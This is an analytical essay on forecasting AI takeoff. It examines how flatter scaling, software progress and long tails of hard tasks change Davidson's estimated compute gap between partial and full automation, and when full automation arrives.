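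### Why flatter loss need not mean flatter progress on tasks

The power-law calculation assumes that a given loss corresponds to a given share of tasks. This assumption is the weakest step in connecting scaling laws to Davidson's gap.

Suppose a mistake at any step of a task ruins the result, and a company will use AI only if the whole task succeeds 90 percent of the time. A 50-step task then requires an error rate of about 0.21 percent per step, and a 100-step task about 0.105 percent. Halving the error rate from 0.21 percent therefore makes AI usable for every task between those lengths. The effect on the economy is small if such tasks are 2 percent of paid work, but very large if they are 40 percent. If the next large group of tasks has 1,000 steps, the error rate has to fall by another factor of ten before AI can do much more of the work.

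The number of tasks gained per OOM is the error reduction per OOM multiplied by the number of tasks that each unit of reduction makes usable. If the first factor halves and the second doubles, the task curve is as steep as before.

People who build and use these systems describe such thresholds. In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois attributes the feeling of sudden progress partly to reliability crossing the point where tools become useful in practice. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a similar impression of GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, writing that incremental improvements had tipped them over an "invisible capability line", beyond which they could handle many harder coding problems.

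Better pretraining can't explain much of Willison's example on the OpenAI side. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports the GPT-4.5 team's view that even small improvements in loss can change a model's behaviour disproportionately, because a model that predicts text better has learned more of the structure behind it. But nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that most of its measures of capability sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived.

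OpenAI's figures are log-perplexities, another name for pretraining loss. This is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and says a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That drop in loss means the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 40 to 47 percent. Nobody would expect new mathematics from those two percentages alone. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The comparison may also be a little off, since OpenAI changed how its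 models split text into tokens after GPT-4.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss began to fall much faster, but two capability indices stayed on trend. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models benefit from producing longer outputs. A model that makes poor use of extra output could have a much lower loss than its predecessor but do only slightly better on long tasks.

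Loss still matters because everything else may depend on it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan, who is more sceptical of loss as a basis for safety limits, agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If they are right, a loss curve that stayed flat would eventually hold back the task curve, because later training would have less to work with. The years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 show that this can take a long time.

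Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. That plot would show how much loss changes with each order of magnitude of compute, but we would still need a way to convert loss into tasks.

### What one order of magnitude buys

Another approach skips loss and compares AI with people directly. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt speculates that each OOM of effective compute could buy all of the following at once:

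- three times as many copies of the AI
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, such as going from 2,000th best in a field to 100th

In place of the third item, Greenblatt mostly prefers a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations in ability within a profession. The main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams where the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus. Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute between the two models at 1 to 1.5 OOMs. The reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1.

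The rank and standard-deviation versions give different slopes for the same range of ability. In a profession of 2 million people, someone at the bottom of the top quarter ranks 500,000th. Moving from there to first place takes 4.4 OOMs at a factor of 20 in rank per OOM. The same distance is about 4.3 standard deviations, which takes 3.6 OOMs at 1.2 standard deviations per OOM. Greenblatt expects progress around the level of top humans to be slower than the standard-deviation version predicts, and progress beyond it to be faster than the rank version predicts, so the slope may not be constant even within a single profession.

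Greenblatt is writing about the period after AI matches top human researchers, when he thinks automated research might add 6 OOMs of effective compute in a year. That period is beyond the upper end of Davidson's gap, so the figures don't transfer directly. The exams are also much narrower than paid work. But they do give a slope from AI systems to compare with Davidson's, which was based on brains.

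Davidson calculates from brain size and IQ that 2 OOMs of training compute correspond to 110 IQ points. At 15 points per standard deviation, that is 7.3 standard deviations, or about 3.7 per OOM. Greenblatt's estimate from brains is similar, at 3 to 6 per OOM depending on how brain size translates into training compute, but he gives it less weight than the record of AI systems. At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, 110 points would take about 6 OOMs instead of 2, and Davidson's narrower IQ range, from 70 to 125, would take about 3 instead of 1.

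This probably overstates the difference, since Greenblatt's OOM also goes toward more copies and higher speed, and all of it could go toward quality instead. Still, the brain comparison is one reason Davidson's average is as low as 4 OOMs, and that comparison assumes a slope about three times as steep as the one Greenblatt sees in AI.

Others estimate the gap by comparing it with the jump between GPT models. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander puts GPT-3 and GPT-4 about 2 OOMs of compute apart. He reasons that the gap should be larger than that, because AI able to do every job is probably further ahead of AI able to do a fifth of them than GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3. This comparison is useful because people have used both models and have some feel for the difference.

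A "jump" can mean an amount of compute or an amount of improvement, and the two are interchangeable only while the slope stays the same. If scaling gets flatter, a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4 is still one jump ahead in compute but less than one jump ahead in ability. Someone who says full automation is two jumps away has to specify which kind, or readers can't tell whether flatter scaling would make the estimate wrong.

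### Davidson's GPT comparison at half the slope

Davidson measures improvement in jumps the size of GPT-2 to GPT-3, and in the *Takeoff speeds report* he estimates that two more would cover the gap in language tasks. If each OOM of compute produces half as much improvement, a jump takes 5 OOMs instead of 2.5, and two jumps take 10. Keeping the 1 OOM reduction for better scaling methods leaves a gap of 9 OOMs, up from 4. This calculation keeps Davidson's judgement that two jumps are enough.

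Similarly, if each doubling of compute added half as many Elo points in Go, going from intermediate amateur to the best player in the world would take 2.4 to 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute, instead of 1.2 to 2.8.

Halving the slope doesn't double Davidson's estimate, though, because some of the evidence has little to do with the slope. Doubling his figures for progress within one domain, animal brains and human brains raises the weighted average from 4.2 to 6.2 OOMs. Also doubling the figure for differences between domains raises it to 7.6. Horizon length stays at 5 OOMs in both cases. Doubling the figure for differences between domains is probably too much, since part of the difference comes from things like the supply of examples. So 6 to 7.5 OOMs is a fairer estimate for half the slope than the 8 that simple division gives.

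Even the lower part of that range barely fits below Davidson's full-automation threshold, because the limits of 2022 systems leave room for at most 7 or 8 OOMs there. His best guesses put the two thresholds only 4 OOMs apart, so a wider gap requires moving at least one of them.

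## Which end of the gap moves, and what that does to the date of full automation

A gap of 4 OOMs can grow to 7 if either end moves. If the 20 percent threshold is 10^29 FLOP instead of 10^32, AI becomes useful much sooner than Davidson expected, and full automation still takes 10^36 FLOP. If the 20 percent threshold is right but full automation takes 10^39 FLOP, useful AI arrives on schedule, but the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute. Takeoff lasts longer in both cases, but full automation comes earlier in the first and later in the second.

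### How the model spreads tasks along the compute axis

Anyone using the Full Takeoff Model chooses a full-automation threshold and a width for the gap. From those two numbers, the code works out how much compute every other share of tasks needs. It uses a step called a unit, which is the seventh root of the gap:

unit = gap^(1/7)

The 20 percent threshold is therefore seven units below full automation, and the other shares also sit at fixed numbers of units. For a gap of 10,000, a unit is a factor of about 3.7, or 0.57 OOMs. With a full-automation threshold of 10^36 FLOP, the thresholds are:

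| Share of tasks AI can perform | Units below full automation | Effective compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | 10^36 |
| 50 percent | 4 | 5.2 × 10^33 |
| 20 percent | 7 | 10^32 |
| 10 percent | 8.5 | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 5 percent | 9.5 | 3.7 × 10^30 |
| 0 percent | 10.5 | 10^30 |

Between these points, the code interpolates linearly on a logarithmic scale. AI starts to automate tasks at 10^30 FLOP, which is half a gap below the 20 percent threshold. The starting point stays half a gap below that threshold whatever gap width the user chooses.

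The curve gets steeper towards the top. AI gains about 9 percentage points per OOM up to 10 percent of tasks, 17.5 between 20 and 50 percent, and 22 between 50 and 100 percent. Davidson seems to have picked this shape partly for convenience. He expected the gap from about 1 to 20 percent to be at least roughly as large as the gap from 20 to 100 percent, but in the table the first is 1.9 OOMs and the second is 4.

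### Why a wider gap can bring full automation sooner

The lower end of the gap affects the date because, in the model, AI speeds up its own development and attracts money once it can do some of the work. Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, which would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Spending then grows faster. For example, the labour and capital going into chip research grow by about 4 percent a year before wake-up and 17 percent after.

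With a full-automation threshold of 10^36 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, wake-up takes about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. If the gap is 6 OOMs and the full-automation threshold stays the same, wake-up takes only about 10^28 FLOP. The investment surge and AI's help with research then both start much earlier, and 10^36 FLOP becomes attainable sooner.

In Davidson's own trials of the model, shortening takeoff by two years in this way delayed full automation by three years, so AI that can automate 20 percent of tasks must have arrived five years later. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, one strategic consequence of a fast takeoff is that people have less time with partly capable AI but more time before fully capable AI arrives.

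By the same reasoning, Davidson concludes that avoiding full automation before 2060 probably requires both a high threshold and a narrow gap. A high threshold alone might not be enough, because AI worth trillions of dollars could arrive decades earlier and help reach it.

The lower end can't fall indefinitely, since AI in 2022 was automating very little. When drawing random inputs for the 10,000 simulations, Davidson redrew any combination in which AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research and development. In the formula, the 1 percent point lies below full automation by about 1.47 times the width of the gap. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP and the largest run so far took 3 × 10^24, the 1 percent limit rules out gaps wider than about 7.8 OOMs.

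A critic who reviewed the model's code objects that this trade-off holds only if nothing else changes with the gap. If the gap is wide because many tasks are awkward to hand over to AI, that might also make it harder for plentiful AI labour to compensate for scarce human labour in research. It might also mean that companies will only pay for AI that is cheap to run.

To represent this, the critic widened the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs at a fixed threshold, made AI and human labour poorer substitutes in research, and switched off the option of using longer thinking in place of training compute. Takeoff became slower and full automation came later, contrary to Davidson's rule that a wider gap means earlier full automation. The example somewhat favours the critic's conclusion, because Davidson finds that the longer-thinking option by itself brings full automation forward by about five years. But the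 objection is sound, because the rule describes what happens when a user changes one input, and whatever makes the real gap wide may well change others.

### Flatter scaling raises the upper end

If scaling turns out flatter than expected from some point onwards, the tasks AI could already do at that point need no more compute than before. Only the thresholds beyond it rise. Suppose each OOM buys half as much as Davidson assumed:

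- If scaling flattens at the 20 percent threshold, that threshold stays at 10^32 FLOP and full automation rises to 10^40.
- If scaling had already flattened at the largest run of 2022, both thresholds rise. The 20 percent threshold was about 7.5 OOMs above that run and is now 15 above it, at 3 × 10^39 FLOP. Full automation rises to 3 × 10^47.

The gap is 8 OOMs in both cases, but in one of them even partial automation is almost out of reach. That case also puts full automation more than 6 OOMs above Cotra's estimate of the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, so few forecasters would accept it. Neither change brings full automation forward. The size of the gap alone isn't enough to tell which case a forecaster has in mind.

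Davidson gives dates for three combinations of threshold and gap, alongside the dates from Cotra's method, which leaves out the help AI gives to research:

| Full-automation threshold (FLOP) | Gap | Implied 20 percent threshold (FLOP) | Full automation, as computed in 2023 | Transformative AI by Cotra's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 OOMs | 10^30 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 10^36 | 4 OOMs | 10^32 | 2044 | 2050 |
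| 10^39 | 6 OOMs | 10^33 | 2050 | 2062 |

Both ends of the gap rise from row to row, so the table mixes two effects. A higher full-automation threshold delays the date, and the wider gap offsets part of that delay. Davidson raises both together because long horizons would probably raise the upper threshold more than the lower one. If the gap stayed at 4 OOMs, the modeled date for a threshold of 10^39 would be later than 2050.

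The last row also seems to contain an error. Davidson lists the differences between the two methods as 5, 6 and 8 years, but 2050 and 2062 are 12 years apart.

These dates are now mainly useful for comparing the rows, because effective compute has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. The 2025 recalibration of his model started from a version that predicted full automation in 2040. Updating the growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Lowering the upper threshold alone, by almost 4 OOMs to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, moved it to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028, so at the newer growth rates, full automation arrives about six years earlier with the lower threshold.

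The recalibration also starts from the lower end of the gap. It takes an estimate that AI systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could automate 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and adds the orders of magnitude of compute that remain before full automation. A wider gap therefore means a higher full-automation threshold and a later date. In the slow scenario, AI in 2024 could do only 1 percent of the tasks and full automation is 8 orders of magnitude away, at 10^35 FLOP.

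This is the better starting point for asking about flatter scaling, because researchers can at least test what existing systems do, while nobody can observe the compute needed for full automation. But 2.5 percent is still a judgement. The recalibration gives 1 to 10 percent as a reasonable range, and the choice of value shifts the upper threshold.

### A flaw in the task formula

To represent this kind of flattening in the Full Takeoff Model, a user would raise the full-automation threshold from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and widen the gap from 4 to 7 orders of magnitude, which keeps the 20 percent threshold at 10^32. When the critic tried this, the investment surge came about 2.5 years earlier, even though the change was meant only to make the hardest tasks harder.

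The cause is the unit. In a gap of 7 OOMs, each unit is a full OOM instead of 0.57. Since the code places the easy tasks a fixed number of units below the 20 percent threshold, a wider gap pushes them down:

10 percent threshold = 20 percent threshold ÷ gap^(1.5/7)

The compute AI needs to reach wake-up, at 6 percent of tasks, and set off the surge falls from about 5 × 10^30 FLOP to 5 × 10^29. This tenfold drop comes only from the formula.

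The effect is strong enough to outweigh a change that makes most tasks harder to automate. The critic raised Kokotajlo's inputs from 3 × 10^29 FLOP and a gap of 2 OOMs to 10^33 FLOP and a gap of 5 OOMs. Wake-up still comes earlier, even though the 20 percent threshold rises about threefold and the full-automation threshold rises by a factor of more than 3,000.

The critic then rewrote the formula so that thresholds below 20 percent are fixed fractions of the 20 percent threshold. The fractions reproduce Davidson's best guess when the gap is 4 OOMs. The 50 percent threshold becomes a weighted average of the two ends of the gap:

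50 percent threshold = 0.00508 × full-automation threshold + 0.99492 × 20 percent threshold

The table compares the two formulas for the harder case. All figures are in FLOP.

| Share of tasks | Original inputs (10^36, 4 OOMs) | Davidson's formula (10^39, 7 OOMs) | Critic's formula (10^39, 7 OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |
| 50 percent | 5.2 × 10^33 | 10^35 | 5.1 × 10^36 |
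| 20 percent | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10 percent | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 5 percent | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 | 3.7 × 10^30 |
| 0 percent | 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 10^30 |

With the critic's formula, the early milestones stay where they were, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

The critic also tried a change in the other direction. Suppose AI can do 20 percent of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, and then some trick, comparable to getting a model to reason step by step, lets it do the rest with almost no extra compute. In Davidson's version, wake-up comes three years later than in the baseline, because closing the gap raises the compute needed for the easy tasks to 10^32 too, and full automation comes only a little over a year earlier. With the critic's formula, wake-up doesn't move and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier.

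The repair works below 20 percent, but above that it puts the added difficulty in an odd place. The critic meant to describe a world in which the most difficult tasks are harder than expected. However, the weighted average raises the 50 percent threshold by almost the full 3 OOMs, so nearly all the added difficulty falls on tasks between 20 and 50 percent. The top half of the tasks still spans 2.3 OOMs, as in Davidson's best guess. A formula that matched the critic's scenario would leave the 50 percent threshold near 5 × 10^33 and widen the range above it. The 11-year takeoff is therefore one possible result of flatter scaling, and it would change if the extra difficulty were placed elsewhere.

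According to the critique, Davidson commented on it before publication and defended the original formula, arguing that if tasks are bunched together above 20 percent, they are probably bunched together below it too. This is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about either part of the curve. If AI's abilities turn out to be more uneven than expected, the easy tasks might well be easier and the hard ones harder. His argument is much less convincing once AI can do some of the easy tasks, because researchers then know roughly how much compute those took, and flatter scaling later on can't lower that figure.

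*GATE* largely avoids the problem. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting level until effective compute reaches the lower threshold, so a wider gap has no easy tasks below that threshold to push down. But GATE's gap is a fraction of a longer distance. If users raise the full-automation threshold by 3 OOMs and leave the fraction at 0.52, the gap widens from 5.6 to 7.2 OOMs and the lower threshold rises by the other 1.4. To keep the lower threshold unchanged, they would have to raise the fraction to about 0.62.

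### Hard tasks and the meaning of "100 percent"

Davidson's curve has no tail of especially hard tasks, and the model has no setting to add one. With a gap of 4 OOMs, going from 90 to 100 percent automation takes less than half an OOM more compute, and going from 99 to 100 percent takes just 11 percent more.

The shape of this tail is central to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can do. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a limit, I, which grows exponentially.

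If no human task needs more than some maximum amount of computation, I_max, AI reaches full automation on a definite date. In their simulations of this case,

share automated = log I ÷ log I_max

This is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, like the line with a slope of 20 points per OOM. Korinek and Suh set the remaining time to 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, the two ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. They argue that there is a maximum to the computation human tasks can require because the brain's computing capacity is finite.

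If there is no maximum, they use a Pareto distribution, which has an infinitely long tail:

share left for people = I^(−λ)

The constant λ sets how quickly the tail thins out. Each OOM removes the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so some always remain. The curve on which each OOM yields 25 percent less than the one before has this shape, with λ at about 0.125. On that curve, going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks takes 8 OOMs, as does going from 99 to 99.9 percent.

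Korinek and Suh also combine the two, so that AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but a long tail remains. In their simulation, wages collapse during the burst of automation, then start to rise around the ninth year, when the economy has built up enough capital to make human labour scarce again. With full automation, wages don't recover, because capital can do anything a worker can. A small tail of unautomated tasks can therefore make a large difference to people's incomes.

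Their argument for a maximum doesn't transfer directly to Davidson's gap, because the brain's capacity limits the compute needed to do a task, and Davidson's thresholds measure the compute needed to train a system that can do it. The nearest equivalent for training is Cotra's estimate that evolution, which produced human abilities, used 10^41 FLOP. If that is a ceiling and the 20 percent threshold is 10^32 FLOP, the gap is at most 9 OOMs. Davidson treats the evolution estimate as a strong but not absolute limit, with a 4 percent probability that training would need more compute.

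Some tasks may stay unautomated for reasons unrelated to compute. Korinek and Suh suggest that society may reserve the work of priests, judges and lawmakers for people even when machines could do it. A ban on AI judges, for example, would not change the effective-compute gap, but it would keep actual automation below 100 percent.

A long tail also makes the definition of full automation matter more. Like Davidson, *GATE* allows some tasks to remain unautomated, requiring only "essentially all" of them, while Korinek and Suh's model requires every task. On the Pareto curve above, raising the threshold from 99 to 99.9 percent widens the gap from about 15 OOMs to 23.

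Stopping at 99 percent might still transform the economy. In a simplified calculation by Davidson, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1 ÷ (1 − x), because everyone can move to the tasks that remain. Automating 99 percent would therefore multiply output by at least 100, assuming people can move and have the other inputs they need. But the missing 1 percent is measured by what people earned from those tasks in 2020. As automated work becomes cheaper, the remaining human work would take up a growing share of spending, and could eventually account for most of it.

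The fixed list of tasks also makes it hard to account for new kinds of work. Davidson suggests including any important new tasks in the full-automation threshold and assuming that human tasks hold back the economy more. The critic replies that the threshold would then depend on which jobs exist when AI reaches it, so users would have to start with a forecast of the future economy, which is what the model is meant to produce.

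Korinek and Suh get around this by breaking work down much further. Writing prompts for AI is a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether it is good enough, all of which people already did. Davidson also intends his tasks to be the smallest pieces of work. Using smaller pieces makes it more plausible that the list of tasks stays the same, but also makes it harder to measure what share of them AI can do.

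A forecaster who expects a long tail can avoid much of this by choosing an endpoint below full automation. The gap between automating 20 and 90 percent of tasks is about 3.5 OOMs on Davidson's curve and 7.2 on the Pareto curve. Both gaps are finite, and neither depends on the last tasks to be automated, such as those of judges or priests.

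## Software progress and longer thinking as substitutes for training compute

Developers can cross the gap without more training compute by finding better algorithms or letting a trained model think for longer. Davidson's framework measures a better algorithm by the compute it replaces, so a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the operations is worth 1 OOM. The capability gained from better software therefore depends on the slope, meaning how much capability rises with each OOM of compute.

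When scaling is flatter, it takes more training compute to match the same gain from software. Suppose a new training method raises the share of tasks AI can do by 10 percentage points. If each OOM of training compute adds 20 points, developers would need about three times as much compute to get the same gain, so the method is worth half an OOM. If each OOM adds only 10 points, they would need ten times as much, so the method is worth a full OOM.

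### The same software at two slopes

Take a gap of 4 OOMs, with physical compute growing by 0.6 OOMs a year and software adding 0.5. Crossing the gap takes 4 / 1.1, or 3.6 years. If the slope halves, the gap widens to 8 OOMs, and the new crossing time depends on what stays constant about software:

- **Fixed multiple:** Each year's new algorithms still cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. Software stays at 0.5 OOMs a year, and crossing takes 8 / 1.1, or 7.3 years.
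- **Fixed gain:** Each year's new algorithms still add 10 percentage points of capability. That is now worth 1.0 OOM, and crossing takes 8 / 1.6, or 5 years.

If the slope falls to a fraction f of its old value, the general formulas are

fixed multiple: time = gap ÷ (f × (compute growth + software growth))

fixed gain: time = gap ÷ (f × compute growth + software growth)

where the gap and the growth rates are the original ones.

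| Slope compared with the baseline | Gap | Time with a fixed multiple | Time with a fixed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 4 OOMs | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Half | 8 OOMs | 7.3 years | 5.0 years |
| A quarter | 16 OOMs | 14.5 years | 6.2 years |
| Close to zero | No limit | No limit | Just under 8 years |

If software progress alone adds a fixed 10 points a year, the crossing from partial to full automation never takes more than 8 years, because there are only 80 points to cover. If software progress instead multiplies effective compute by a fixed factor, it doesn't protect against flatter scaling, because it only saves compute, which flatter scaling makes less useful.

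Both calculations assume that scaling gets flatter from now on. Perhaps it was always flatter than forecasters thought, and they gave compute too much credit for past progress. In the example, AI gains 22 points a year, 12 from compute and 10 from software. If compute contributed only 6, software contributed the other 16, which is 1.6 OOMs a year at the flatter slope. Compute and software together then add 2.2 OOMs a year, so crossing the doubled gap of 8 OOMs takes 8 / 2.2, or 3.6 years, and takeoff is no longer than before. A halt in compute growth would also matter less, because software alone would cross the gap in 5 years, compared with 8 years in the original example.

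### Telling a fixed multiple from a fixed gain

The 2023 model assumes a fixed multiple, because Davidson's formula treats every form of algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute. Doubling the gap while keeping the growth rates constant gives the 7.3 years.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme version in which algorithmic efficiency accelerates but capabilities do not, for example because capabilities reach a hard ceiling. Researchers would keep finding ways to do the same training with fewer operations, but using the saved operations for more training would no longer make models more capable.

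The gain from a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, is naturally described as a fixed multiple of training compute, because a better optimizer does the same job in fewer steps. That description fits reinforcement learning on coding problems less well, because this kind of training can teach a model things that more text prediction might not.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) provides some evidence on the later stages of training. Ivanov used only the underlying model's pretraining loss and the release date to predict how 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier.

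Ivanov's equation adds the same yearly gain whatever the quality of the underlying model, so it has the fixed-gain form. It explains 90 percent of the variation in scores. But the models span only 18 months, and an equation in which the gain from later training rose or fell with the quality of the underlying model might fit just as well.

A cleaner test would be to train models of several sizes with both an old and a new method, then plot capability against the logarithm of compute. If the new method acts as a fixed multiple on compute, its curve is the old one moved left, and the difference in capability shrinks as the curves flatten. If it adds a fixed gain in capability, its curve is the old one moved up, and the difference in compute grows as the curves flatten. The test can't distinguish these cases if the results form straight lines with the same slope, because moving a straight line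 left looks the same as moving it up. The most useful data would therefore come from models large enough to show the flattening, which are also the most expensive to train twice.

### How much of the progress comes from software

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how the slope affects estimates of software progress. Its estimate uses the equation

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the slope, here per e-fold increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. They then used that k to work out b for other models and measured how fast b rose at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

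e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

On average, k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about 6, or 0.8 OOMs a year. The three families give very different answers:

| Family used to estimate the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× |

A flatter slope raises the saving in two ways. It means software accounts for more of the observed progress, so b rises faster, and it makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. If b had risen by 0.26 a year in every case, going from the Llama 2 slope to the Llama 3.1 slope would have raised the saving to only about 9×. This is the same effect as in the example where scaling had always been flatter than forecasters thought.

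Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1× to 50× a year, or 0 to 1.7 OOMs. With compute growing by 0.6 OOMs a year, that range alone means crossing 4 OOMs could take from 1.7 to 6.7 years.

Other estimates are just as far apart, partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates progress at about 30 percent a year, counting only improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 and excluding the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

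At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds algorithmic progress of 16 to 60× per year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. A commenter on the paper's forum version objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. That would make these models easy to match with less compute.

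The lower estimates are more relevant to the effective-compute gap than the catch-up figure, because the developer closest to full automation has nobody to catch up with. Catching up means reaching a capability that another developer has already shown to be possible, often with that developer's model available to learn from.

Most of these estimates also count better data as software, as does the definition in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of old and new recipes and datasets. They found that from 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the training compute needed by 12× and model changes reduced it by 3.7×.

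Anthropic has since published figures for much larger models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some took far less. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

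A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used at most twice as much compute as *GATE* estimates for the largest training run at the beginning of 2025, or 0.3 OOMs more. Physical compute can explain only a small part of these models' improvement, so software in the broad sense must explain most of it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the figure. The word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models used more, as a commenter replying to backslashN points out. A small training run can also benefit from a large one if developers train the smaller model on the larger model's outputs. *A Rosetta Stone* excludes such distilled models because their own training compute understates the total compute that went into them.

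Effective compute is uncertain even when physical compute is known exactly. If software efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 counts as about 7 × 10^28, roughly 3 OOMs below Davidson's 20 percent threshold. If it has grown sixfold a year, the same run counts as about 5 × 10^30, or 1.3 OOMs below the threshold.

### Software gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests the assumption that an algorithm has the same multiplier for training runs of any size. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models in a range of sizes: LSTMs, modern transformers, and "retro" transformers without several improvements made since 2017. The modern transformers beat the retro ones by about the same multiple at every size, as the assumption implies.

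The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different. To reach a removable loss of 3.4, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times less. The reason is that transformers have a larger scaling exponent. If α₁ is the old exponent and α₂ the new one,

compute saving = constant × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

With the exponents Droppo and Elibol measured, the saving grows about 1.5-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. An advance like this makes the scaling curve steeper, so it counters flatter scaling more directly than an advance that saves a fixed multiple of compute.

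Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 training runs and estimated a total compute saving of about 3,360× since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that saving came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla law. The extrapolation is long, because their largest models had 29 million parameters and the 2023 runs used about 10^22 FLOP.

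If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of software progress also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Suppose developers keep using the same modern transformer design and only make the training runs larger. The design's efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, because its advantage over them grows with scale. It shows no improvement relative to an ordinary transformer, because it stays exactly twice as efficient.

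Slower compute growth would then slow software progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in its forecasts that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. Suppose that 0.3 of the 0.5 OOMs a year from software in the earlier example depends on compute growth. If compute growth halves from 0.6 to 0.3 OOMs a year, software progress falls to 0.35, and crossing 4 OOMs takes 6.2 years, compared with 5 years if software progress were independent of compute growth.

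Davidson now accepts that scale-dependent gains inflate some estimates of progress, but thinks the effect is small for the way AI companies probably measure it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms appear to save about 3.3×. If the company had tested them at the 2025 scale instead, it would have measured a saving of 2.5×.

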